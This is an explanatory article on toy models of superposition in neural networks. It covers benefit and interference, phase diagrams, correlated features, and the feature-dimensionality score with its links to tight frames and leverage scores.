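# Feature dimensionality and the geometry of correlated features in toy models of superposition

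## What are features, dimensions and superposition?

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's head in a photograph or a mention of Martin Luther King in a sentence. A layer that holds 500 numbers has 500 dimensions, but it can represent more than 500 features if features share dimensions and the network tolerates some confusion between them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in very small networks. The features that shared a space formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Researchers have since studied why these shapes form and what happens to them when some features tend to occur together, as they do in real photographs and text.

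### A hidden layer as a space

A neural network transforms its input in steps called layers. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and the state of a hidden layer on any one input is a list of m numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional space, or equivalently of a vector, which is an arrow from the origin to that point. Two numbers give a point on a plane, three give a point in three-dimensional space, and the same algebra works for thousands.

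The toy models assume that each feature has its own direction in such a space. If W_i is the vector for feature i and x_i is how strongly the feature is present, the hidden vector is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … over all the features. Early evidence for this came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models attach to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Researchers call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. It has exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points to quantities that language models lay out along curves and to concepts that take up several dimensions.

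To read feature i back, we take the inner product of the hidden vector with W_i, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The inner product is zero when two vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). If all the feature directions have length one and are orthogonal to each other, the readout for feature i is exactly x_i, with no contribution from the other features.

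A space with m dimensions can contain at most m mutually orthogonal directions. To see why, take a set of nonzero, mutually orthogonal vectors and suppose one of them were a weighted sum of the others. Its inner product with that sum would be zero, because it is orthogonal to every term. But the sum is the vector itself, and a nonzero vector's inner product with itself is its squared length, which is not zero. So none of the vectors is a weighted sum of the others, which means they are linearly independent, and an m-dimensional space can contain at most m linearly independent vectors. On a plane with two perpendicular arrows, for example, any third arrow must lean towards or away from at least one of them.

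An m-dimensional space has room for only m exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with m for a fixed tolerance on the angle. This makes superposition seem plausible in large networks, where a feature could overlap slightly with many others without overlapping seriously with any of them.

There is no settled definition of a feature in a real network. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property a human would understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They wrote with the third in mind but did not insist on it. The problem does not arise in their toy models, because they made up the features themselves.

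### The toy model

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, meaning that the feature is absent. Otherwise, the number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and represents the feature's strength. S is the feature's sparsity, and p = 1 − S is the probability that it is active. Many features of the world seem to be sparse. For example, most patches of an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a library do not refer to Martin Luther King. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice.

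The network has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The first step compresses n numbers into m, where m is smaller than n. W is a table with m rows and n columns, and its column W_i is the direction of feature i. The second step is meant to recover the original n numbers. Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged, so entry i of Wᵀh is the inner product of h with W_i, the readout described above. The bias b adds an adjustable constant to each entry, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Because the same W is used for writing and reading, each feature has a single direction. Sharing W also keeps the network small. With five features and two hidden dimensions, training adjusts ten weights and five biases.

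Training searches for the W and b that make the output x′ as close as possible to the input x, where "close" means a low value of the loss

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

added up over features and over many inputs. The factor I_i is the importance of feature i. It stands for the fact that a task rewards some knowledge more than other knowledge: a network that sorts photographs by breed of dog has much to gain from detecting floppy ears and little from detecting the colour of the sofa. An error on a feature of importance 1 costs twice as much as the same error on a feature of importance 0.5.

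A network can also drop a feature by setting W_i to zero and using the bias to output the same value every time. The best constant under squared error is the feature's mean, which is p/2 for these inputs, so a dropped feature that is active one time in ten (p = 0.1) gets a bias of 0.05.

The baseline is the same network without the ReLU, whose output is WᵀWx + b. This linear network does roughly what principal component analysis (PCA) does, which is the standard statistical method for compressing data and keeps the few directions along which the data vary most. Elhage and colleagues trained both versions with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network stored the five most important features along five orthogonal directions and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the inputs were. The ReLU network did the same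 when every feature was always active, but it stored more than five features as the inputs became sparser. The less important features shared dimensions first, and at high sparsity all of them did. The ReLU makes sharing worthwhile because it can remove some of the confusion between features that sharing causes.

### Reading a Gram matrix

Substituting the first step into the second gives the output ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The geometry therefore affects the output only through WᵀW, the Gram matrix. This matrix has one row and one column per feature, and the entry in row i and column j is the inner product of W_i and W_j.

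Shi and colleagues work through a convenient small case, with three features in two dimensions. The directions have length one and point 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-pointed star. The inner product of two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, −1/2, which gives this matrix:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1** | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
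| **Feature 2** | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| **Feature 3** | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature directions. A 1 means the network stores the feature at full strength, and a 0 means it has dropped the feature. The other entries show the overlaps between different feature directions. Each row gives the coefficients for reconstructing one feature. For feature 1, the output before the bias and the ReLU is x_1 − x_2/2 − x_3/2. The last two terms are interference, the change that other active features make to the reconstruction of feature 1.

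This arrangement works well when one feature is active but badly when several are. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, at strength 0.8. Multiplying by the matrix gives 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. With the bias at zero, the ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero and the reconstruction is perfect. If feature 2 is also active, at 0.6, the matrix gives 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7. Feature 3 still comes out correctly at zero, but both active features come out too low. If all three are active at equal strength, the three arrows cancel and the hidden vector is zero, so no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

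A network that gave features 1 and 2 a dimension each and dropped feature 3 would have a Gram matrix with 1, 1 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ideal would be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, since it reproduces every input exactly. This is impossible for three features in two dimensions because it requires three mutually orthogonal directions.

### Features that occur together

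So far each feature has been active or absent independently of the others, but real features often occur together. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same photographs because animals have all three, and corners, windows and doors appear together on buildings. Elhage and colleagues modeled this with correlated sets of features. A single random draw determines whether all the features in a set are active or all are absent, and each active feature then gets its own strength.

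Toy Models of Superposition also uses anticorrelated sets of features, in which at most one feature is active at a time. Features for the language of a sentence are an everyday example, since a sentence in Finnish is seldom also in Portuguese. With probability S, every feature in the set is zero. Otherwise, one feature chosen at random has a strength between 0 and 1, and the rest are zero.

This makes a large difference to crowding. Two features that are each active on 5 per cent of inputs are active together on one input in 400 if they are independent, one in 20 if they belong to a correlated set, and never if they belong to an anticorrelated set. Features in a correlated set are still not copies of one another, because their strengths vary separately. The correlation coefficient between two of them is 3(1 − p)/(4 − 3p), which is just under 0.75 when p is small. If fur and ears belong to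 such a set, a picture with fur also has ears, but the prominence of the fur doesn't predict how prominent the ears are.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Here, "neuron" means only a hidden dimension that an activation function, such as the ReLU, acts on individually. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is one explanation for such neurons, because if a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. Superposition differs from polysemanticity in that it is a claim about the angles between feature directions, not an observation about single neurons.

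The toy model shows the gap clearly because its hidden layer has no activation function. Applying any rotation O to the hidden space replaces W with OW. The Gram matrix becomes (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW, which equals WᵀW because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing. The outputs and the loss therefore stay the same, so asking which hidden coordinate holds a given feature is meaningless. Features share dimensions of the space, and only the lengths of their directions and the angles between them matter.

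If two features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each coordinate responds to one feature. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees changes the directions to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both coordinates now respond to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without reference to coordinates. Under their definition, each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature, and a single decoder must be able to recover all the features to a stated accuracy. The rotated features are not in superposition by this definition because their directions don't overlap. The survey also describes networks with spare capacity in which several features share a neuron only because of the random starting weights.

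Researchers disagree about how mixed the neurons of large language models are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons in image networks. The essay estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-authored, found that most neurons in a related model have a single or dominant function, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Other groups report similar results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts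 at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features extracted with specially trained tools.

If these results hold up, they weaken the case for superposition among neurons, but they do not settle whether it occurs in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. The residual stream is more like the toy model's hidden layer than the neurons are, because no activation function acts on its individual coordinates. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition-type compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

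Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, want a complete list of a network's features. With such a list, they could hope to check that nothing in a model corresponds to, for example, deceiving its user. The list would be fairly easy to get without superposition, since the features would lie along orthogonal directions and, in favourable cases, along the neurons themselves. Superposition makes this harder because there are more feature directions than dimensions. Unrelated features can also have overlapping directions, so similarity between directions is a poor guide to whether features are related. Researchers usually respond by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Nobody has the true list of a real model's features to compare the result with, but the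 toy model's true features are known, so researchers can see exactly which of them share a dimension.

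## Why does a network store two features in one dimension?

Storing an extra feature lowers the loss because the network can then reconstruct that feature's value. It also raises the loss if the new feature's direction overlaps with others. Elhage and colleagues call these two effects feature benefit and interference. In a linear network, interference raises the loss at least as much as storing the extra feature lowers it, but a ReLU removes most of the interference when features are rare.

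### Benefit and interference in a linear network

Take a linear network without a bias, and inputs that vary independently with mean zero and variance one. Adapting work by Saxe and others on how linear networks learn, Elhage and colleagues wrote its loss as

L = Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

where ‖W_i‖² is the squared length of feature i's direction. The first sum is the feature benefit. A feature with no direction contributes its full importance to the loss, and a feature with a direction of length one contributes nothing. The second sum is the interference, which is zero only if all the directions are orthogonal.

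Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features. With W = [1, 0], it stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second, for a loss of 1. With W = [1, −1], it stores both at full length, so the first sum is zero, but the overlap of −1 counts once for each feature and the loss is 2. Shortening both weights to 1/√2 in size reduces the loss to 1, which only matches the loss from storing one feature.

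No choice of weights does better than giving m features a dimension each and dropping the rest. W maps n-dimensional inputs into m dimensions, so it sends at least n − m mutually orthogonal input directions to zero. The network loses all information along those directions, and with equal importances each adds 1 to the loss. The total is therefore at least n − m, which is the loss from storing m features and dropping the others. Shi and colleagues give the same lower bound for linear networks that use separate weights for writing and reading. If some features are more important than others, storing the most important ones becomes the best choice.

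Linda's forum post *If you're training any type of toy model of superposition* describes experiments that trained linear networks to compress three, four or five features into two dimensions, mostly with exactly one feature active at a time. Under squared error, the arrangements varied from run to run without a clear pattern. For three features, the best triangle and the best orthogonal arrangement tie, each with an expected loss of 1/3. Superposition can therefore appear in a linear network because of its random starting weights, even though it doesn't lower the loss.

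Sparsity doesn't help the linear network, because a single active feature is enough to cause interference. If feature 1 is active alone, the readout for an overlapping feature 2 is wrong whether the overlap is positive or negative. Making features rarer reduces both the frequency of this error and the benefit of storing feature 2 by the same factor.

### What the ReLU and the bias remove

To see what changes with a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues grouped the inputs by how many features are active:

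L = (1 − p)ⁿ L_0 + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + … + pⁿ L_n

Here L_k is the sum of the losses for every possible choice of k active features. With five features and p = 0.05, about 77 per cent of inputs have no active feature, 20 per cent have one and 2 per cent have more than one. The first two terms therefore matter most when active features are rare.

L_0 is simple. With no active features the output is ReLU(b), so a positive bias causes an error and a negative bias costs nothing. The loss with one active feature is

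L_1 = Σ_i ∫ I_i (x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖²x_i + b_i))² dx_i + Σ_{i≠j} ∫ I_j ReLU((W_i · W_j)x_i + b_j)² dx_i

with each integral running over strengths from 0 to 1. The two sums are again feature benefit and interference, but the interference is now inside a ReLU. If the biases are zero and W_i · W_j is negative, the ReLU returns the correct value of zero for the absent feature j, as it did for the three-pointed star. Negative interference is therefore free as long as only one feature is active.

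Positive interference still causes errors, but a negative bias can remove them if the interference is small. If two directions of length one overlap by 0.1, feature i alone produces a false reading of up to 0.1 for feature j. A bias of −0.1 on feature j turns every such reading into zero. Shi and colleagues point out that the same bias also lowers feature j's reading when that feature is active, so a strength of 0.8 comes out as 0.7. The network can partly compensate by lengthening W_j. If its squared length is 1.1, the reading of feature j becomes 1.1x_j − 0.1, which is exact at full strength and slightly too low below it. Lengthening W_j also increases its overlaps, so this works well only when the positive interference is already small.

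Neither remedy fully handles inputs on which several overlapping features are active. The interference then affects features whose correct value isn't zero, and the contributions of several features can add up. This can happen in a large network even when p is low, since 400 features with p = 0.05 give an average of 20 active features per input. But only overlapping features interfere with each other. If each feature overlaps with just a few others, it will rarely be active at the same time as one of them.

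### The smallest case

Two independent features in one dimension are enough to show the trade-off numerically. Both have importance 1 and the same p, and their strengths are uniformly distributed, as before.

With W = [1, −1] and no bias, the hidden layer holds the single number h = x_1 − x_2, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If at most one feature is active, the sign of h indicates which one and its size gives the strength, so the reconstruction is perfect.

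If both features are active, the output for the stronger one is too low and the output for the weaker one is zero. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 give h = 0.2 and outputs of 0.2 and 0. Each output is too low by 0.6, the strength of the weaker feature. In general, the total squared error is twice the square of the smaller strength. The smaller of two uniform random numbers has a mean square of 1/6, so the expected error is 1/3 when both features are active. This happens with probability p², and the expected loss is therefore p²/3.

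With W = [1, 0], the network always reconstructs the first feature perfectly and doesn't represent the second. If it outputs zero for the second feature, the expected loss is the mean of x_2², which is p/3. If the bias instead supplies the feature's mean, p/2, the expected loss falls to the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

| p | Opposite pair, [1, −1] | One feature dropped, output zero | One feature dropped, output its mean |
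|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0167 | 0.0160 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0333 | 0.0308 |
| 0.3 | 0.0300 | 0.1000 | 0.0775 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.1667 | 0.1042 |
| 0.8 | 0.2133 | 0.2667 | 0.1067 |

Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, while the opposite pair causes an error only when both features are active, so the pair's loss shrinks with p² and the other losses shrink roughly with p. At p = 0.1, the pair's loss is about one ninth of the loss from dropping a feature and outputting its mean. The two losses are equal when p²/3 = p/3 − p²/4, which gives p = 4/7, or about 0.57, and the pair has the lower loss below that value.

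This threshold comes from comparing fixed weights. Training can also adjust the lengths of the directions and all the biases, so the threshold for a trained network may differ somewhat.

The result depends on the ReLU. If the encoder is still [1, −1] but the decoder is the best linear function of h, the decoder can explain only half of each feature's variance, because the two features contribute equally to the variance of h. Shi and colleagues make this point for features that are either on or off, and it also holds for uniform strengths. The total error is then the same as if one feature were represented perfectly and the other dropped, as in the linear network. The ReLU decoder leaves a fraction 2p/(4 − 3p) of each feature's variance unexplained, which is about 5 per cent at p = 0.1 and reaches one half at p = 4/7.

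Sharing a dimension is less useful when the two features differ in importance, because the network reconstructs both inaccurately when they are active together. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* derives the losses for importances of 1 and r. Storing both features in one dimension gives an expected loss of p²(1 + r)/6, while dropping the second gives rp/3 if the network outputs zero in its place. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing has the lower loss only when p is below about 0.18, or 0.16 if the network uses a bias to output the dropped feature's mean instead of zero.

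The post also adds a penalty on large weights, as is common in training. An opposite pair needs two large weights where a single stored feature needs one, so the penalty discourages sharing. With a strong penalty and very rare features, the best of the candidate solutions sets both weights to zero and stores neither feature.

### The phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training many networks with two features and one hidden dimension. The first feature always had importance 1. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10, and p, which was the same for both features, from 1 down to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They then recorded the length of the second feature's direction and how much it overlapped with the first. There were three outcomes:

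- The network ignores the second feature, whose direction has a length near zero. This happens when the feature is relatively unimportant and features are common.
- The second feature gets the whole dimension and the network drops the first. This happens when the second feature is much more important and features are common.
- The two features share the dimension as an opposite pair. This happens when features are rare, and the range of importances over which it happens widens as they become rarer.

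Physicists call a map like this a phase diagram, after the charts of the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam. Elhage and colleagues also drew a theoretical version by calculating the loss for [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] at every point and picking whichever had the lowest loss. It has the same three regions as the diagram from the trained networks.

The boundaries in the theoretical diagram are sharp because the candidates are separate sets of weights, each with its own loss curve. Each loss changes smoothly with p, but the best weights jump where the lowest two curves cross. In the equal-importance example above, this happens at p = 4/7, where both losses are about 0.109. As p increases past this value, the slope of the lowest loss drops from 0.38 to 0.05. Physicists call this a first-order phase change because the loss is continuous but its slope jumps. Freezing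 water is similar, since ice and liquid are equally stable at the freezing point but there is no gradual series of states between them.

The second diagram has three features in two dimensions. Two have importance 1, and the importance of the third varies. Elhage and colleagues compared four solutions. The network can drop the third feature, drop one of the other two, pair the third feature with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the third its own dimension. The formulas from the smallest case apply here because features in orthogonal dimensions don't interfere. If the third feature is less important than the others, pairing it with one of them gives a lower loss than pairing the other two. If it is more important, pairing the other two is better. An important feature can therefore avoid interference even when features are rare, which isn't possible with only one dimension.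 The theoretical diagram leaves out solutions in which all three features overlap, such as the triangle. Larger shapes like this become important with more features.

### McGrath's exact solution

The theoretical diagrams compare only a few candidate weights, so they can miss better ones. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found one such case in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He calculated the expected loss for every possible pair of weights in the network with two features, one dimension and no bias. The calculation treats absent features separately and integrates only over the inputs for which the ReLU's argument is positive.

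Most of the minima resembled the candidates that Elhage and colleagues had considered, but another regime appeared when both features were common and important. Both weights are then close to 1/√2, so the features share a direction even though they are uncorrelated. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realized this could happen without correlation.

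When two features share a direction, both outputs equal the average of the two strengths. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.6, both outputs are 0.7, much closer than the 0.2 and 0 that opposite directions give. If only one feature is active, at 0.8, both outputs are 0.4, whereas opposite directions would give the exact strengths. Averaging therefore works better when both features are usually active. Correlation makes the features active together more often at the same p, so it also favors a shared direction.

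With these weights and equal importance, averaging the two features gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. A network with a bias can get the same loss by dropping one feature and outputting its mean. McGrath's network has no bias, so it cannot output a constant for the dropped feature, and averaging gives a lower loss than dropping.

Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, calculated where the best arrangement changes when the two features are equally important. The best opposite weights are slightly larger than 1 in magnitude, about 1.05 at p = 0.5, because longer directions partly correct the low readings when both features are active. This slightly lowers the opposite pair's loss and raises the threshold from 4/7 to about 0.582, above which the common direction has the lower loss.

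Gerraty also found that both arrangements are local minima at every p between 0 and 1, meaning that any small change to the weights increases the loss. Training can therefore settle in the worse arrangement. McGrath noted that, near a boundary, training can reach the best solution from a considerably smaller range of starting weights than a worse one. A phase diagram drawn from trained networks thus depends on both which solution is best and where training ends up.

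McGrath found that the switch between the opposite pair and the common direction appears to be a jump, but that in another part of the diagram the best weights vary smoothly with sparsity. This smooth variation explains why the diagram from trained networks looks blurry near the point where its three regions meet. The theoretical diagram can't show the variation because it allows only three fixed sets of weights.

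### Smooth and abrupt changes in larger networks

The change can also be gradual when there are many features. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other with directions of near-zero length, even though all the features had identical statistics. The share of stored features rose continuously with the number of hidden dimensions until the network stored them all.

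Their explanation compares the same two losses as in the two-feature case. Dropping a feature adds the same loss however many dimensions the network has, while storing it causes interference, which shrinks as the number of dimensions grows because the directions can spread further apart. Storing all the features gives a lower loss once the number of dimensions reaches roughly E log(n/E), up to a constant factor, where E is the average number of active features. So each feature is still either stored or almost entirely dropped, but with thousands of features the total can change in very small steps.

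Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain why a feature's share of a dimension can jump or change gradually as its importance changes. If each additional part of a dimension reduces a feature's error more than the last (increasing returns), it is best to give some features a whole dimension and others nothing, and a small change in importance can switch a feature from one to the other. If each additional part helps less than the last (diminishing returns), it is better to divide the space between features. In the models they studied, common features gave increasing returns and rare features gave diminishing returns.

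Scherlis and colleagues also redrew the phase diagram for Elhage and colleagues' reconstruction model, with six features in three or five dimensions, and found that its details depend on the activation function. In their own model, which computes a function of the features instead of reconstructing them, a feature's share of a dimension rose steadily from zero to one as its importance increased. In the reconstruction model, the share stayed close to one half across a large part of the diagram, presumably because pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

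## What fraction of a dimension does a feature occupy?

The share of a dimension that stayed near one half in that phase diagram has an exact definition, which depends only on the weight matrix W. Elhage and colleagues reached it by way of a cruder average. The squared Frobenius norm of W, written ‖W‖²_F, is the sum of the squares of all its entries, which equals the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. A stored feature usually has a squared length near 1 and a dropped feature has one near 0, so ‖W‖²_F roughly counts the stored features. The ratio

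D* = m / ‖W‖²_F

is therefore the average number of dimensions per stored feature. Nelson Elhage noticed that this average stuck at 1 and at 1/2 as the inputs became sparser, and Chris Olah then proposed a score for individual features.

Individual scores are useful because different arrangements can have the same average. If 30 dimensions each hold an antipodal pair, they hold 60 features, so D* is 1/2. The same 30 dimensions could instead hold ten features with a dimension each and ten pentagons in the other 20. That also makes 60 features with an average of 1/2, but ten of them have a full dimension and the other 50 have 2/5 of one.

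### The definition and four worked values

The feature dimensionality of feature i is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one. The numerator is the squared length of the feature's direction, which measures how strongly the network represents the feature. For the denominator, we project every feature direction onto the line through W_i, square each projection and add them up. This measures how many features share that line. The sum includes feature i itself, whose own term is ‖W_i‖², so D_i is never more than 1. For a dropped feature with W_i = 0 the formula gives 0/0, and the convention is to set D_i to 0.

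Take directions of length one, so that the numerator is 1 and each projection is the cosine of an angle.

- If a feature is orthogonal to all the others, its own term is 1 and the rest are 0. D_i = 1/1 = 1.
- In an antipodal pair, the partner's projection is −1, which squares to 1. D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- In a triangle, each of the other two directions is 120 degrees away and has a projection of −1/2, which squares to 1/4. D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
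- In a pentagon, two directions are 72 degrees away, with projections of about 0.309, and two are 144 degrees away, with projections of about −0.809. The squares are 0.095 and 0.655, and two of each add up to 1.5. D_i = 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5.

When two features of different lengths share a single dimension, the longer one occupies more of it. If their weights are 1 and −0.5, the denominator for both is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The first feature has D = 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the second has D = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

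### Why regular shapes give simple fractions

In all four examples, D_i is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features in them. This holds whenever the feature directions have length one and form a tight frame, meaning that their squared projections onto any unit vector add up to the same number c.

To find c, choose m mutually orthogonal directions of length one and add up the squared projections of all n features onto all of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared projections of one feature onto the m directions add up to its squared length, which is 1, so the grand total is n. But each of the m directions contributes c, so the total is also mc. Therefore c = n/m, and

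D_i = 1 / (n/m) = m/n.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to explain the fractions seen in trained toy models. A regular polygon with n corners gives 2/n, and a tetrahedron, with four features in three dimensions, gives 3/4. Different shapes can give the same fraction. A cube and a square antiprism, which is a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees, both have eight corners in three dimensions, so both give 3/8.

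A tight frame doesn't have to be symmetric about the origin. Two vectors of equal length at right angles form a tight frame, even though both lie in the same half of the plane. The vectors in a tight frame can also differ in length, in which case D_i = ‖W_i‖²/c and longer vectors get a larger share of a dimension.

### The same quantity under another name

Scherlis and colleagues call a feature's share its capacity and define it as

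C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)².

C_i equals D_i. Multiplying the top and bottom of D_i by ‖W_i‖² turns the numerator into ‖W_i‖⁴, which is (W_i · W_i)², and turns each term Ŵ_i · W_j in the denominator into W_i · W_j before squaring. Shi and colleagues spell out this algebra. They also list six other quantities that come up in discussions of capacity, including how many different messages a layer can hold at a given numerical precision, whereas C_i measures only the overlap between feature directions.

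The second formula gives D_i directly from the Gram matrix, as the square of the diagonal entry divided by the sum of the squares in its row. The triangle's first row was 1, −1/2, −1/2, which gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 as before. The formula also shows that rotating the hidden space or multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves D_i unchanged.

Scherlis and colleagues found a statistical meaning for D_i as well. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and all have variance v. Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout for feature i is the sum of (W_i · W_j)x_j over all j. Its covariance with x_i is ‖W_i‖²v, and its variance is v times the sum of the (W_i · W_j)². The squared correlation between x_i and its readout is therefore

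(‖W_i‖²v)² / (v · v Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²) = D_i.

So D_i is the fraction of the feature's variance that this linear readout can explain. For an antipodal pair, D_i is one half, which is also the limit for a linear decoder in the smallest case.

### Why the shares add up to at most m

Elhage and colleagues observed that the dimensionalities of all the features add up to the number of hidden dimensions when the features are "packed efficiently". Fred Zhang, then a PhD student at Berkeley, explained this in a comment published with their paper. The explanation uses leverage scores, which numerical analysts use to decide which rows of a large matrix to keep when approximating it with a smaller one. In the present notation, the leverage score of feature i is

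τ_i = max over x of (W_i · x)² / Σ_j (W_j · x)².

For any direction x, the ratio is the proportion of the total squared projection onto x that comes from feature i. The leverage score is the largest value of this ratio over all directions. If a feature is orthogonal to all the others, its score is 1, because the other features have zero projection onto its direction.

When x = Ŵ_i, the ratio equals D_i. Since τ_i is the maximum of this ratio, D_i ≤ τ_i.

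It remains to add up the leverage scores. Assume that the feature directions span all m dimensions. We can then stretch and squeeze the hidden space until their squared projections add up to 1 in every direction. This doesn't change the leverage scores, because it only relabels the directions x over which we take the maximum. In the stretched space the denominator is 1 for every x of length one, and the numerator is largest when x points along feature i. The leverage score is then the squared length of feature i's new direction. By the same counting argument as for tight frames, with c = 1, these squared lengths add up to m. If the directions span fewer dimensions, the argument works inside the space they do span, and the total is the rank of W, which is the number of dimensions they span. Hence

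Σ D_i ≤ Σ τ_i = rank(W) ≤ m.

Scherlis and colleagues proved the same bound in a different way, and Ivanov and colleagues derived D_i ≤ τ_i from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The sum can be smaller than the rank. Two directions of length one at 60 degrees to each other span a plane, but each has D = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, so the total is 1.6. Both leverage scores are 1, since each feature alone accounts for the direction orthogonal to the other. The total is 0.4 below the rank because the two directions overlap, which the network could have avoided by making them orthogonal.

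The total equals the rank only if D_i = τ_i for every feature. Ivanov and colleagues show that this requires each nonzero W_i to be an eigenvector of WWᵀ, meaning that multiplication by WWᵀ only rescales it. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are orthogonal if their scaling factors differ, so the features fall into mutually orthogonal groups. Within each group, the squared projections add up to the same number in every direction of the group's subspace, which makes the group a tight frame. For example, a triangle in two dimensions and an antipodal pair in a third give 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3. Scherlis and colleagues had already proved that only arrangements of this kind reach the bound. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) relates these results to frame theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such sets of vectors.

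Trained toy models come close to the bound. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 of them with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The sum of the D_i was close to m throughout, falling slightly short when features were very rare. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a smaller replication in which the sum reached the bound in networks that stored 16 or 17 features in 5 dimensions and 41 to 46 features in 20.

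Leverage scores could themselves measure a feature's share. Scherlis and colleagues considered an equivalent definition, whose values always add up to the rank, but noted that it jumps more easily when the weights change. They suspected, without checking, that it corresponds to reading the feature with the best linear decoder instead of Wᵀ. This is true for uncorrelated features of equal variance, because the best linear prediction of x_i from Wx explains a fraction W_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W_i of the variance of x_i, which is the leverage score. In the 60-degree example, the best linear decoder recovers both features perfectly, while Wᵀ leaves a fifth of each feature's variance unexplained.

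### What the score leaves out

D_i depends on a feature's length only relative to its overlaps with other features. If a feature's vector has length 0.001 and is orthogonal to all the others, the numerator and denominator of D_i are both 0.000001, so D_i = 1, as for a fully stored feature. Yet the readout returns only a millionth of the feature's strength. If the length falls to exactly zero, D_i drops from 1 to 0.

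Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) prove in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* that D_i is discontinuous only when a feature's vector shrinks to zero and some direction in the space is orthogonal to all the other features. In a crowded network with no unused direction, a tiny vector always overlaps with much longer ones, so its score is correctly close to zero. Researchers often ignore features below some minimum length as a precaution, but the results can then depend on the cutoff. In earlier work by Tajfar and Tajfar, a cutoff alone produced a 24.8 per cent apparent failure of a well-known regularity.

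To correct this, Tajfar and Tajfar add a small positive constant λ to the denominator. With λ = 0.01, the score of the tiny vector falls from 1 to about 0.0001, while the score of a feature in an antipodal pair falls only from 0.5 to about 0.498. They tested whether the total behaved as expected on 12 trained toy models, using 21 values of λ, and reached the same conclusion each time. Ignoring short vectors instead of adding λ reversed the conclusion for two of the models.

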